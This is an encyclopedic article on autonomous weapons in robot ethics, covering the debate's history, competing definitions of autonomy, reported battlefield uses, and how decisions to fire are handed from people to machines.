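# Autonomous weapons and military robots in robot ethics: human control, delegation and responsibility

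## How military robots entered robot ethics

Robot ethics, or roboethics, is the branch of applied ethics that deals with the design, use and treatment of robots. It covers surgical machines, toys, driverless cars and robots that look after the elderly, and it has included weapons since its earliest years. The debate about weapons centres on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without a further human decision about each one. Philosophers, roboticists and lawyers disagree about whether anyone may use such weapons, who is responsible for the deaths they cause, and how much control a person must keep over them. A few dozen academics began the debate, and within about ten years diplomats were discussing it at the United Nations in Geneva.

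Gianmarco Veruggio, a roboticist at Italy's National Research Council, coined the term "roboethics" for a symposium in Sanremo in early 2004, where roboticists asked philosophers, jurists, sociologists and anthropologists to help them lay the foundations of the field. In *Roboethics*, Veruggio and Operto (2006) wrote that they expected the public and governments to give robotics the same ethical scrutiny as nuclear physics and bioengineering, and that they wanted the profession to begin that scrutiny first. But they also reported that the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui had met roboticists who regarded their work as purely technical and saw no moral responsibility in it, as well as others who worried about particular uses or about the gap between rich and poor countries.

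In 2005 the European Robotics Research Network (EURON) funded a project to map the new field of robot ethics, and its participants met in Genoa in February and March 2006. The resulting *Roboethics Roadmap* (2006) drew on more than fifty scientists and technologists. They looked ten years ahead and set aside robot consciousness and robot rights as premature. They considered the conduct of the people who design, manufacture and use robots, but not any ethics that engineers might one day build into the machines.

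The Roadmap gives military robots little more than one of its forty-two pages. It sorts them into intelligent weapons (autonomous tanks, missiles, uncrewed aircraft), humanoid robot soldiers, and "superhumans", meaning soldiers in powered exoskeletons. The benefits it lists include fewer deaths in the army that has the robots, and "unemotional behaviour, potentially more ethical than humans". The problems include machines that cannot cope with the disorder of a hostile setting, behaviour that nobody can predict because the machine has learned it, and the difficulty of assigning liability for crimes. Each point is a single line without supporting argument, but most were still disputed years later. The Roadmap recommends public debate, more awareness among scientists on military projects, and working groups on compliance with international rules. It proposes no limit on the weapons themselves,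 although Veruggio and Operto thought military robots serious enough to need a separate investigation.

### Asaro's question and an armed robot

Peter Asaro, a philosopher then at Umeå University in Sweden, published an account of the field in the same journal issue as Veruggio and Operto. In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Asaro (2006) pointed out that "ethics in robotics" can mean the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, or the ethics of how people treat robots. A hospital robot that hands out scarce drugs in an epidemic is an example of the first, since whoever writes its rule for choosing between patients has made a decision about fairness. The second includes whether engineers should build a robot soldier at all, and the third includes whether a robot could ever have rights. The Roadmap dealt only with the second. Asaro wanted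 a single framework for all three because he thought they shared the same underlying problem of how to distribute responsibility when people and machines act together.

He therefore treated robots as socio-technical systems, assemblies of people and machines that have to be judged as a whole. SWORDS, a small American ground robot, illustrates the idea, though he did not write about it. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008) describes it as a machine of about 150 pounds, made by Foster-Miller, that could carry a machine gun, a grenade launcher or an anti-tank rocket launcher. It could steer itself towards a location by satellite navigation, while a soldier at a safe distance fired the weapon. In April 2008 the press reported that the US military had grounded several SWORDS units in Iraq. According to early accounts, the robots had pointed their guns at friendly soldiers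 without being commanded to. According to later accounts, this had not happened, and the only malfunctions had been in development and testing. Lin and colleagues concluded that the full story had not yet come out.

If one of those robots had fired, blaming it would make no sense, since it has no ethics to violate. Blaming the operator might be unfair if the operator had given no command. The engineers who wrote the control software, the firm that sold it, the officers who accepted the test results and the commander who sent the robot on patrol would all have contributed to the shot. Looking at only one of them, or only at the machine, would give the wrong answer about what happened and what to fix.

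Asaro also proposed placing machines on a scale of moral agency instead of sorting them into moral agents and mere tools. A robot at the low end makes choices that matter morally, even if it makes them as blindly as a pair of dice. Robots higher up reason with principles their designers have given them, and those above them can learn new ethical lessons. Full moral agency might require consciousness, or the capacity to feel pain or fear death. Children already occupy a similar middle position, because they act but the law does not hold them fully responsible. For Asaro, the practical danger was that people would place a machine too high on the scale too early and so escape blame for what they had done with it.

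For practical answers he turned to liability law. A corporation, like a robot, is not a person, yet courts make it pay when its products hurt someone, and they can do this without an agreed moral theory. This approach works well for a robot vacuum cleaner but is less obviously suited to a machine designed to hurt people. Lin and colleagues noted that nobody had tested product liability law on robots with much autonomy.

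Asaro expected weapons to be the hardest case and among the first to arrive. He wrote that armed forces deliberately kept "humans-in-the-loop", meaning that a responsible person decides what to fire at and when, because military command depends on clear responsibility. His claim that courts usually punish senior commanders and excuse the soldiers who obeyed them was overstated. Obedience to orders has been no automatic defence since the Nuremberg trials, and a US court-martial convicted only a lieutenant for the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. Asaro thought the technology of 2006 could already remove the person from many of these systems, and that the pressure to do so would grow as the systems became more complex. He did not yet take a position on whether a society may build such weapons at all.

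### The rules of war and the steps of an attack

Most of the argument that followed uses terms from just war theory, the moral theory of when a war may be fought (*jus ad bellum*) and how (*jus in bello*). The usual requirements for going to war are proper authority, a just cause, a right intention, last resort, a reasonable chance of success, and a good that outweighs the evil of the war. Most theorists judge the decision to go to war separately from conduct in it. A soldier who murders villagers, for example, commits a crime whether or not his country had a right to be fighting there.

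Robots do not declare wars, so they affect *jus ad bellum* only indirectly. Asaro, Robert Sparrow and Noel Sharkey all worried that a government that risks no soldiers will go to war more readily. Lin and colleagues replied first that robots do not change the conditions for a just war. This is true, but it does not address the worry that leaders will ignore those conditions more often. Their second reply is stronger. Better armour and longer-range missiles also reduce the risk to one's own side, and nobody proposes giving them up for that reason.

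The legal counterpart of *jus in bello* is international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules recur throughout the debate on autonomous weapons.

Distinction is the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives. Lin and colleagues considered it the main technical obstacle for a robot, which would have to tell combatants from civilians reliably.

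Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, so it permits some civilian deaths that the attacker foresees. The traditional moral defence of this is the doctrine of double effect, which allows a person to cause a harm he foresees if he does not intend it, does not use it as his means, and has a good enough reason. Lin and colleagues used "proportionality" mainly for a different demand, that an army use no more force than its goal requires, such as artillery rather than a nuclear bomb to clear a hillside. They found it easy to imagine a robot meeting that demand as well as a human does, and perhaps it could. But their optimism does not carry over to the legal rule, because working out the least force that will take a hill is a different task from deciding how many civilian deaths taking it would justify.

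Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take beforehand to spare civilians. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. The philosopher Michael Walzer similarly argued that soldiers have a moral duty to actively reduce the risk to civilians, even when this increases the risk to themselves. How much risk they must accept is unclear. Lin and colleagues asked whether a pilot must fly lower, and how accurate a bomb must be before he may drop it from high up.

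Military planners divide an attack into a sequence of steps called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. If the target is a truck on a road, a sensor first detects it (find), then a person or machine establishes where and what it is (fix) and keeps it in view (track). The next step is to choose a weapon and decide whether an attack is lawful and worthwhile (target). The attacker then fires (engage) and checks the damage to see whether the attack worked (assess). Different legal rules apply at different points in the chain. A mistake about what the truck is leads to a breach of distinction, the weighing of civilian harm belongs mostly to the targeting step, and the duty to call off the attack lasts until the weapon can no longer be recalled. A machine can carry out some of the steps while people keep the others, as with SWORDS, where a soldier still controlled the firing.

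### From the first papers to Geneva

Between 2006 and 2008 a small group of writers set out most of the positions that people still defend. In 2007 Sparrow published a philosophical attack on autonomous weapons, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin wrote a 117-page technical report on how to build a robot that would use lethal force ethically. Arkin described the work as very preliminary in a summary that Schneier (2008) reprinted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, a post on his security blog. Sparrow later told BMLV (2010), the Austrian defence ministry, that these issues had looked like science fiction ten years earlier, but that the success of the Predator and Global Hawk drones had turned them into urgent policy questions.

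The main authors and their positions are:

- Robert Sparrow, philosopher: nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths an autonomous weapon causes, so it is wrong to use one.
- Ronald Arkin, roboticist: engineers may be able to build robots that obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.
- Noel Sharkey, computer scientist and roboticist: robots cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants, and states should prohibit autonomous weapons.
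- Peter Asaro, philosopher: people must not delegate the decision to kill to a machine.
- Jürgen Altmann, physicist: armed uncrewed vehicles endanger peace even under remote control, and need arms control treaties.
- Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, writers on machine morality: lethal decisions should stay with people, but a ban would be hard to define and to verify.

Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney took a position closer to Arkin's in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a December 2008 report written for and funded by the US Office of Naval Research. They wrote that they wanted to guide research on military robots, not hinder it. They reported that the United States had already sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, that Congress had demanded that a third of ground combat vehicles be uncrewed by 2015, and that the word "ethics" did not appear in the Pentagon's 25-year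 plan for unmanned systems. They adopted Arkin's standard, under which a robot need only behave better than human soldiers do. Since no one could yet program a full morality, they suggested programming robots to obey the laws of war instead, but conceded that this was "much easier said than done". They called for rigorous testing and gradual introduction, and saw no need for a moratorium.

Lin and colleagues also addressed Sharkey's suspicion that armed forces would cite the ethicists they fund as a reason to carry on as before. They replied that such abuse would be easy to spot, but admitted that by then it might be too late for the people harmed. Bekey told BMLV (2010) that the military was a major source of money for robotics and that he had grown "increasingly disturbed" by how it used robots.

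In September 2009 four of the critics, Altmann, Asaro, Sharkey and Sparrow, met in Sheffield, one of them by electronic link, after reading each other's papers. They founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Its *Mission Statement* (2009) called for international talks and proposed that they discuss prohibiting autonomous weapons, on the ground that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". The proposed agenda also included limits on the range and armament of remotely controlled weapons, and bans on robot space weapons and on nuclear arms aboard uncrewed systems. At a workshop in Berlin in autumn 2010, twenty-one participants signed a longer statement, which required that at least one person be personally responsible for every decision to use force. It passed by majority vote despite open disagreement, and the signatories allowed exceptions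 where automation was long customary or where people needed protection from an immediate threat.

*Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013) recounts how larger organisations then joined in. Human Rights Watch approached ICRAC in February 2012, and in October the two met other groups in New York and agreed to campaign for a treaty. One of those groups was Article 36, whose managing partner, Richard Moyes, had taken part in the successful campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. In November Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, and three days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomous weapons. The coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots from the British Parliament on 23 April 2013. Asaro became one of its spokespeople and still was at the time of Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter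 Asaro* (2020).

In May 2014 states held a first informal meeting of experts in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty that has been the main forum for discussing autonomous weapons ever since. The organisers had invited no women as experts, and ICRAC reported an outcry led by the Nobel laureate Jody Williams. That month *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* (Sharkey, 2014) announced that the committee had achieved its first aim, which was to get states to start discussions. States had not yet agreed to any of the prohibitions on the committee's list.

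## What makes a weapon autonomous

When diplomats met in Geneva in 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons, they had no agreed definition of them. There was still none in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. One reason is that operators' tasks are automated gradually, so any dividing line will look arbitrary to someone. Another is that engineers, weapons officials and moral philosophers mean different things by "autonomous".

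### Three senses of "autonomous"

Engineers call a machine autonomous if it operates without direct human control or supervision. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, explained that engineers often reserve "automated" for machines that repeat a fixed routine with little feedback, such as a dishwasher, and "autonomous" for machines that use sensors to cope with a changing environment, such as a self-driving car. He added that both kinds follow almost entirely fixed instructions. A machine can run some functions by itself and leave others to people. The armed drones the United States flew in 2012 could take off, land and circle a location automatically, but people supervised them and made every targeting and firing decision.

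In weapons policy, "autonomous" has a narrower meaning and describes a weapon that selects and attacks targets itself. It doesn't matter how well the weapon flies or how sophisticated its software is. The basic model of the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, flies for hundreds of kilometres with nobody steering it, but it doesn't select its target, because somebody enters the coordinates before launch. Some definitions count a landmine as autonomous, even though it cannot move.

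In moral philosophy, especially in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, an autonomous being governs itself by principles it accepts as its own. It can choose its ends, which is a large part of why people hold it responsible for its actions. No existing weapon is autonomous in this sense. For example, a drone built to destroy radars did not choose that goal and cannot decide to abandon it on the grounds that the war is unjust.

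Arguments about autonomous weapons go wrong when "autonomous" changes meaning partway through. Suppose someone argues that autonomous agents are responsible for their own acts, that a certain weapon is autonomous, and that the weapon, not the commander who launched it, is therefore responsible for the deaths. The first premise is plausible if "autonomous" means self-governing, and the second may be true if it means that the weapon picks its own targets. But picking targets does not make the weapon a self-governing agent, so the conclusion does not follow. Whether the commander is responsible must be argued separately.

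The same mistake can also lead to the opposite conclusion, that there are no autonomous weapons and nothing to regulate, because people wrote the program in every weapon and no program chooses its own ends. Asaro more or less accepts those premises, since he thinks the machines follow fixed instructions, but he still wants a ban. He objects that a machine begins an attack without any human judgement about that attack, which is true even if the machine has no ends of its own.

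Military writing often uses "autonomous" in both the engineering and policy senses, which makes it harder to notice when an argument shifts from one to the other. In late 2026 the Pentagon was setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quoted a memo that describes the command's mission as leading in "autonomous warfare" by building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". "Unmanned" means that nobody is on board, whether a person or the machine chooses the target. Armies that practise autonomous warfare in this sense may only be using a lot of drones, so their practice doesn't show that objections to weapons that choose their own targets come too late.

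Some apparent disagreements about facts come from different definitions of autonomy. In September 2011 Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told a conference in Sanremo that a "truly autonomous" weapon would have to be capable of implementing international humanitarian law, and that nobody had yet fielded one. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law journal Just Security, points out that an Israeli drone, the Harpy, could find and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s. Both statements can be true, because Kellenberger was describing a machine that can apply the law, while the Harpy only selects and attacks targets.

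### The main definitions

The most widely quoted definition is in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which most writers call Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The category includes operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can step in and stop them. Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the 2023 text kept the definition from the original 2012 directive. The older version had "human operator", but the new glossary defines an operator as a person, so dropping "human" did not change the meaning.

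In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. That deadline passed in early September, so a newer text may have replaced the 2023 wording.

The directive contrasts autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which the user intends to use only against "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself onto the target, as long as a person decides which targets to attack. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, so "any tank of this model" is too general.

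Many writers use shorter terms for human control. A person is in the loop if each attack needs their approval, on the loop if they can stop an attack the machine has begun, and out of the loop if they can do neither. The Congressional Research Service matches these to semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons. This is slightly inaccurate, because the directive treats supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon.

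The ICRC's 2021 position defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. This definition is close to the American one and does not exclude mines. After a person activates the weapon, it starts an attack whenever its sensors detect something that fits a general description, which the ICRC calls a target profile. The user therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where.

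Asaro defines an autonomous weapon system as any system that can target and begin to use potentially lethal force "without direct human supervision and direct human involvement in lethal decision-making". He chose the word "system" to cover weapons whose parts may be on different continents, joined only by a communications link. For example, a computer could receive pictures from a surveillance drone, pick a target and direct a missile launched from somewhere else, with no person taking part. Asaro counts all three as one autonomous weapon system.

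Asaro's wording is unclear about weapons that a person supervises without deciding on individual shots. If a weapon is autonomous only when it lacks both supervision and human involvement, a ship's gun is not autonomous while a sailor watches it and can stop it. If lacking either one is enough, the gun is autonomous. The American definition explicitly counts such a gun as autonomous. Asaro's moral position does not depend on the answer, because he holds that a person must judge the legitimacy of lethal force "in each and every case", and the sailor does not do that.

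The definitions also differ in scope. The directive covers non-lethal weapons but leaves out cyber weapons and mines, and it binds only the US Department of Defense. Asaro's covers only potentially lethal force, but he would apply it to some forms of cyber attack, and his principle extends to police and border guards. On six fixed cases, the results are:

| Weapon | Department of Defense | ICRC | Asaro |
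|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Outside the directive, which excludes mines | Yes, in a rudimentary form | Probably, if a pressure plate can "target" someone |
| Ship's close-in defence gun, in automatic mode | Yes, operator-supervised | Yes | Depends on whether supervision alone is enough to exclude it |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remotely piloted drone | No | No | No |
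| Drone that follows a human-chosen target after losing its radio link | No, semi-autonomous | No, if it cannot switch to another target | No, a person chose the target |
| Software that only recommends targets | No; semi-autonomous if it is part of a weapon, otherwise outside the directive | No, a person still decides | No, unless its output triggers the strike |

Asaro ruled out the Predator and Reaper drones by name. The other entries in his column follow from his wording, and those in the ICRC column come from applying the ICRC's general definition to each case.

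### Where the definitions strain

The radar-hunting munition looks clearly autonomous, but a defender of the weapon could argue that the officer who launched it selected the targets by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target. People always choose something, so all three definitions need to specify how narrow that choice must be to count as selecting the target. A soldier might pick one tank, a formation of tanks, all tanks of one model inside a ten-kilometre square, or anything armoured. The Department of Defense counts only the first two as selection by a person. By that standard the munition is autonomous, because the officer names only a type of target and an area, and the weapon selects the individual radars.

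Just Security describes a case that blurs that line. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. May the swarm now search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation? The operator selected those tanks, but the drones must work out which ones they are, and this fits the directive's definition of target selection, the identification of a target for engagement. The directive has no rule for how long, or over how large an area, an operator's choice remains valid.

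The American directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what its users intend, so the same machine can fit both definitions. The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American arms company, can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks in groups, and the company has advertised them as having an operator "on the loop". But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort. If that is how armies use it, the Altius is semi-autonomous in practice. A different order, or perhaps a change of software settings, could make it autonomous without any visible change to the drone.

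The directive partly closes this loophole by requiring a special review of any weapon with a mode in which its users intend it to work autonomously. But it relies on procedure alone for some homing missiles that lock onto a target after launch. It classifies them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only targets the operator selected will be in the seeker's view. If the crew fired the same missile carelessly into a crowded area of sea, it would choose among ships that nobody had selected.

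Software raises the opposite problem, since it may select targets without being what people normally call a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), criticizes officials for still reading the directive with a drone or missile in mind. It proposes that an autonomous weapon is any "agent", in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition is very close to the distributed system Asaro described in 2012, although CSIS wants the United States to build such systems quickly and Asaro wants to prohibit them.

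The paper then says that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Unlike the narrower proposal, this would include software that only recommends targets, such as the Israeli army's Lavender. The wider version may be a sensible rule about what to test and review, but it fails as a definition of autonomy because it includes tools whose suggestions all need a person's approval. If those people approve everything they see, that is a serious problem with how they exercise control.

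### What is known of actual use

A weapon that can select its own targets may not have done so in a given attack. Establishing that it did also requires knowing which mode it was in and what an operator had set it to look for, and outsiders rarely find out. A wreck may reveal the sensors and some of the software, but not what the crew did before launch. The Turkish broadcaster Anews noted in November 2026 that public information does not always show how far people took part in individual attacks.

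The least disputed examples are defensive and fairly old. Since about 1980, navies have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and the Patriot air defence system also has an automatic mode. The directive lets the armed services use operator-supervised weapons of this sort against objects, to defend crewed ships and bases, without the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. The Harpy is from the same generation but goes out to look for its targets.

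The most famous case is much less certain. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that in 2020 forces of the Tripoli government had pursued supply convoys and Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops with armed drones and loitering munitions, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. Some press reports went further and described this as the first killing by an autonomous drone.

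The panel's statement describes how the weapons were programmed, but it does not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or a person whom one killed. The missing data connection does not settle the question, because a munition without a link might be finding its own target or following one that an operator picked earlier. Just Security reports that some analysts concluded that the weapon was fully autonomous, while the manufacturer, STM, disputed this and said that an operator carries out its precision strikes throughout. STM has an obvious interest in that answer, but nobody has published evidence that would refute it. The Libyan case shows only that a weapon which may have been able to choose its own targets was present in a war.

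The claim about Russia's V2U is stronger, but it comes from Russia's enemy. Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, an autonomous loitering munition. According to Just Security, it can operate where jamming has cut off radio control, and it reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. If so, it is an autonomous weapon by every definition in the table. It is still unknown how often it has attacked in that way, how broad its instructions are, and whether its crews usually assign it a particular target first. The CSIS paper does not settle this. It states in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a drone, with Russia coming closest, and in another that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems. The first statement may rest on a demanding standard, which includes planning a route and choosing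 how to strike, but the paper does not reconcile the two.

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters in Operation Spiderweb. The reported human role was larger in this case. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could adjust their course after losing the radio signal, identify and rank targets with onboard image recognition, and detonate on impact. By that account the drones were semi-autonomous, much like the drone in the table that loses its link. The account does not show how many of them finished an attack without a link, or what the software did when the aircraft an operator had chosen was hard to distinguish from those nearby.

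CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, but that a single small attack drone typically needs three to six people. They include a pilot, someone who watches the sensor and jamming data, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides on the attack. Automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine. Both sides have a clear incentive to automate further, because jamming can cut the pilot's link to the drone, and a drone without a pilot needs fewer people.

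The Congressional Research Service reports that US officials have not said publicly whether the country has developed lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security takes the Defense Department's directive on these weapons to mean that the military does not currently authorise any offensive ones. The Congressional Research Service is closer to the text when it says that US policy does not prohibit them. The directive requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before development and again before it enters service, and it allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive that review in urgent cases.

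*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a revised American targeting manual that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The manual predicts a move to systems in which AI begins an action and people monitor it, and suggests that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". This statement is about AI in current use, so it does not rule out the manual's forecast. It also does not necessarily cover older automatic defences, many of which work by simple radar rules.

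There is also no public evidence that the newest general-purpose AI models run inside such weapons. Early in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them in fully autonomous weapons because it did not think they were reliable enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude, or any comparable model, within autonomous weapons. Congress should learn more than the public does, because a law passed for the 2025 budget year requires the Pentagon to report to the congressional defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

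## What is handed over when a machine decides to fire

How much of the decision to fire stays with people depends on what exactly they have passed to the machine. An army can keep most of the decision in human hands even with a weapon that selects its own targets, and can keep very little with one that waits for approval before every shot. In this debate, a handoff is the transfer of a step in the kill chain, or of the authority to carry it out, from a person to a machine. A takeover is the return of such a step to a person, for instance when an operator cancels an attack the machine has begun.

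The word "handoff" comes from jobs in which people relieve one another, as when doctors hand off patients at the end of a shift or control centres hand off aircraft. *Tool*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a medical handoff as a transfer of information together with authority and responsibility. It warns that confusion about who is responsible, or when authority passes, has been a major cause of medical errors. Doctors normally pass on all three together. A targeting computer can receive the information and the authority to fire, but it cannot be held responsible for the result as a doctor can.

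*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats the safe shutdown of a malfunctioning system as a kind of handoff, and notes that handoffs are hard to coordinate when one party leaves unexpectedly. An operator who suddenly has to replace a failing machine must first find out what it was doing.

### How handoffs differ

Delegations differ most obviously in which step of the kill chain the machine takes. The early steps shape the later ones, so handing over "find" or "fix" can affect the decision to fire, although handing over "engage" looks more serious. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) describes research on a cockpit display that would interpret a fighter's sensor data and show the pilot moving icons, marked as friend or foe, with their threat level and likely path. The pilot would still decide whether to fire. But if the software marked a friendly aircraft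 as hostile, he would have almost no other information to judge by, and Sparrow doubted that anyone could still hold him responsible.

A machine may also take over a task without the authority to decide on it. Software can aim a gun and time the shot while an officer decides whether to shoot at all. Conversely, a soldier under orders to press a button whenever a light turns red fires the weapon but has no say in whether to fire. Asaro's proposed rule forbids giving a machine the "authority or capability" to begin lethal force independently of human judgement, so an army that installed an automatic mode would break the rule even if it promised never to switch it on. This is strict, but in the middle of a battle an army could break its promise more easily than it could install a missing function.

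A commander can hand over the decision once, at activation, so that a single order covers every attack until he switches the weapon off or it runs out of fuel. He is then deciding about targets that he has not seen and that may not be there yet. Alternatively, the weapon can require a person's approval for each attack. Many arrangements fall in between, such as permission to attack one group of vehicles, or anything hostile during the next ten minutes.

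Finally, a system has a default for what happens if the person does nothing. A weapon that requires approval holds its fire until someone says yes, while one subject to veto fires unless someone says no. An alert operator with plenty of time might produce the same result under either arrangement, but the results differ when the operator is undecided, busy with another target, or dead.

### In, on and out of the loop

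The usual labels reduce all this to whether a person must approve each attack (in the loop), can stop one (on the loop) or can do neither (out of the loop). Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) described an out-of-the-loop weapon as one that works "without any human input or interaction". The label has to refer to what people can do after activation, because somebody always builds a weapon and switches it on, so no weapon fits that description literally.

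The loop in question is often the OODA loop, a military model of a fight as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) uses it to sort existing weapons. Many modern systems automate every step except deciding on the target, which a person does. The US Navy's Aegis air defence system, in its Auto-Special mode, completes the whole cycle while a person supervises. The Harpy can complete it without supervision, at least in one of its settings.

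These labels indicate roughly who can start or stop an attack, but not whether that person has a real chance to do so. Suppose two bases use the same automatic gun for defense. At the first, the gun fires two seconds after it identifies a target, the operator sees only a dot on a radar screen, and the gun keeps firing if the operator's console fails. At the second, the gun waits thirty seconds, the operator sees a camera picture of the target, and the gun stops if the console fails. Both guns have a person on the loop, but the first operator can do little except watch, while the second could prevent a mistake. Even the second operator might miss it, since experiments and accidents show that supervisors can overlook errors when they have time to catch them.

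The term "in the loop" obscures similar differences, because it describes both an officer who examines one vehicle for five minutes and an officer who approves a list of forty targets with one click.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, recommend shifting the debate from the exact boundary between automation and autonomy to the question of what kinds and levels of control people ought to have over weapons. They expect negotiators to find that question easier to settle. It can at least be answered specifically, since a treaty or an army manual could require that a person approve every attack on a vehicle but only have a veto over attacks on incoming missiles. The three labels alone cannot express such a rule precisely.

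### The same function with different parts

Engineers routinely decide which functions of a complex system to automate and which to leave to people. According to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, this requires knowing the strengths and limits of both people and machines, and the boundary between their roles is not always clear. People may naturally conclude that nothing morally important changes if a machine does a job as well as a person did.

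Mulligan and Nissenbaum (2020), in *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design*, reject that conclusion. They developed their model for any system of people and technology, not for weapons in particular, and they use "handoff" more broadly, for any replacement of one type of component by another. They argue that two components can do the same job and still differ in their ethical and political effects. For example, they examined how passcodes and later fingerprint or face recognition changed access to mobile phones. Owners can unlock their phones either way, but the change shifted the roles of users and developers and created different threats to privacy.

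Abdu, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens*, list five elements that the model examines. Applied to a base whose gunner gives way to an automatic gun, they are:

- The function, or what the system does. The gun protects the base from drones both before and after the change.
- The components. The gunner and the radar remain, but targeting software joins them, along with the company that maintains it.
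- The connections between components. The radar used to inform the gunner, who controlled the gun. Now it feeds the software, which controls the gun while the gunner watches.
- The mode of action, or how one component acts on another. The gunner used to order each shot and now has a button that stops the gun.
- The trigger, or what prompted the change. It might be faster drones, a shortage of gunners, or simply that the software has become available.

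Mulligan also co-wrote that paper, which applies the model to the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau had long protected people's privacy by suppressing some records and swapping others. For 2020 it switched to differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to the published figures. The function was still confidentiality, and the new method arguably served it better. But computer scientists joined the statisticians who designed the protection, and the Bureau stopped publishing the exact populations of census blocks, its smallest areas. A number called epsilon now set the balance between privacy and accuracy. Abdu and colleagues argue that what looked like technical decisions hid choices about values.

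An automatic gun would need a threshold for firing, such as a 90 per cent likelihood that an object is hostile, as rated by its software. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent would mean the gun hit fewer friendly aircraft but let more enemy drones through. The gunner used to make this trade-off himself, and could be more careful on a night when he knew friendly aircraft were about. Now an engineer may have made it years earlier, for every base that bought the gun. Even though the software might shoot down the same drones as the gunner, different people have decided how much risk to accept for friendly pilots, and an investigator would have to question different people after a mistake.

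This doesn't show that the gunner should have kept the job. His judgement may have been worse, and a written threshold is easier to inspect than a tired man's guess. We can use the model to identify what changed, but we still need a moral argument to decide whether the change was acceptable. *Through the Handoff Lens* (Goldenfein, Mulligan and Nissenbaum, 2019) makes a related point about self-driving cars, finding that the interface between car and occupant largely determines the consequences for privacy, autonomy and responsibility. For a weapon with a human supervisor, the interface includes the picture on the screen and the time allowed to look at it.

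### Ten drones and thirty seconds

A simple calculation shows how quickly that time can disappear. The numbers are invented, and they describe a base under attack from small drones.

The radar detects a drone 3,000 metres away, and the drone flies straight at the base at 50 metres per second, or 180 kilometres an hour. The defenders must destroy it before it comes within 500 metres. It therefore has 2,500 metres to cover, which takes 50 seconds. The system needs 8 of those seconds to track and identify the drone, and another 12 after the decision to fire for an interceptor to launch and reach it. In general, the time left for a human decision is

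time = (detection range − minimum distance) ÷ speed − machine time

which here is 2,500 ÷ 50 − 20 = 30 seconds. That is enough to look at a camera picture and perhaps ask another officer about it.

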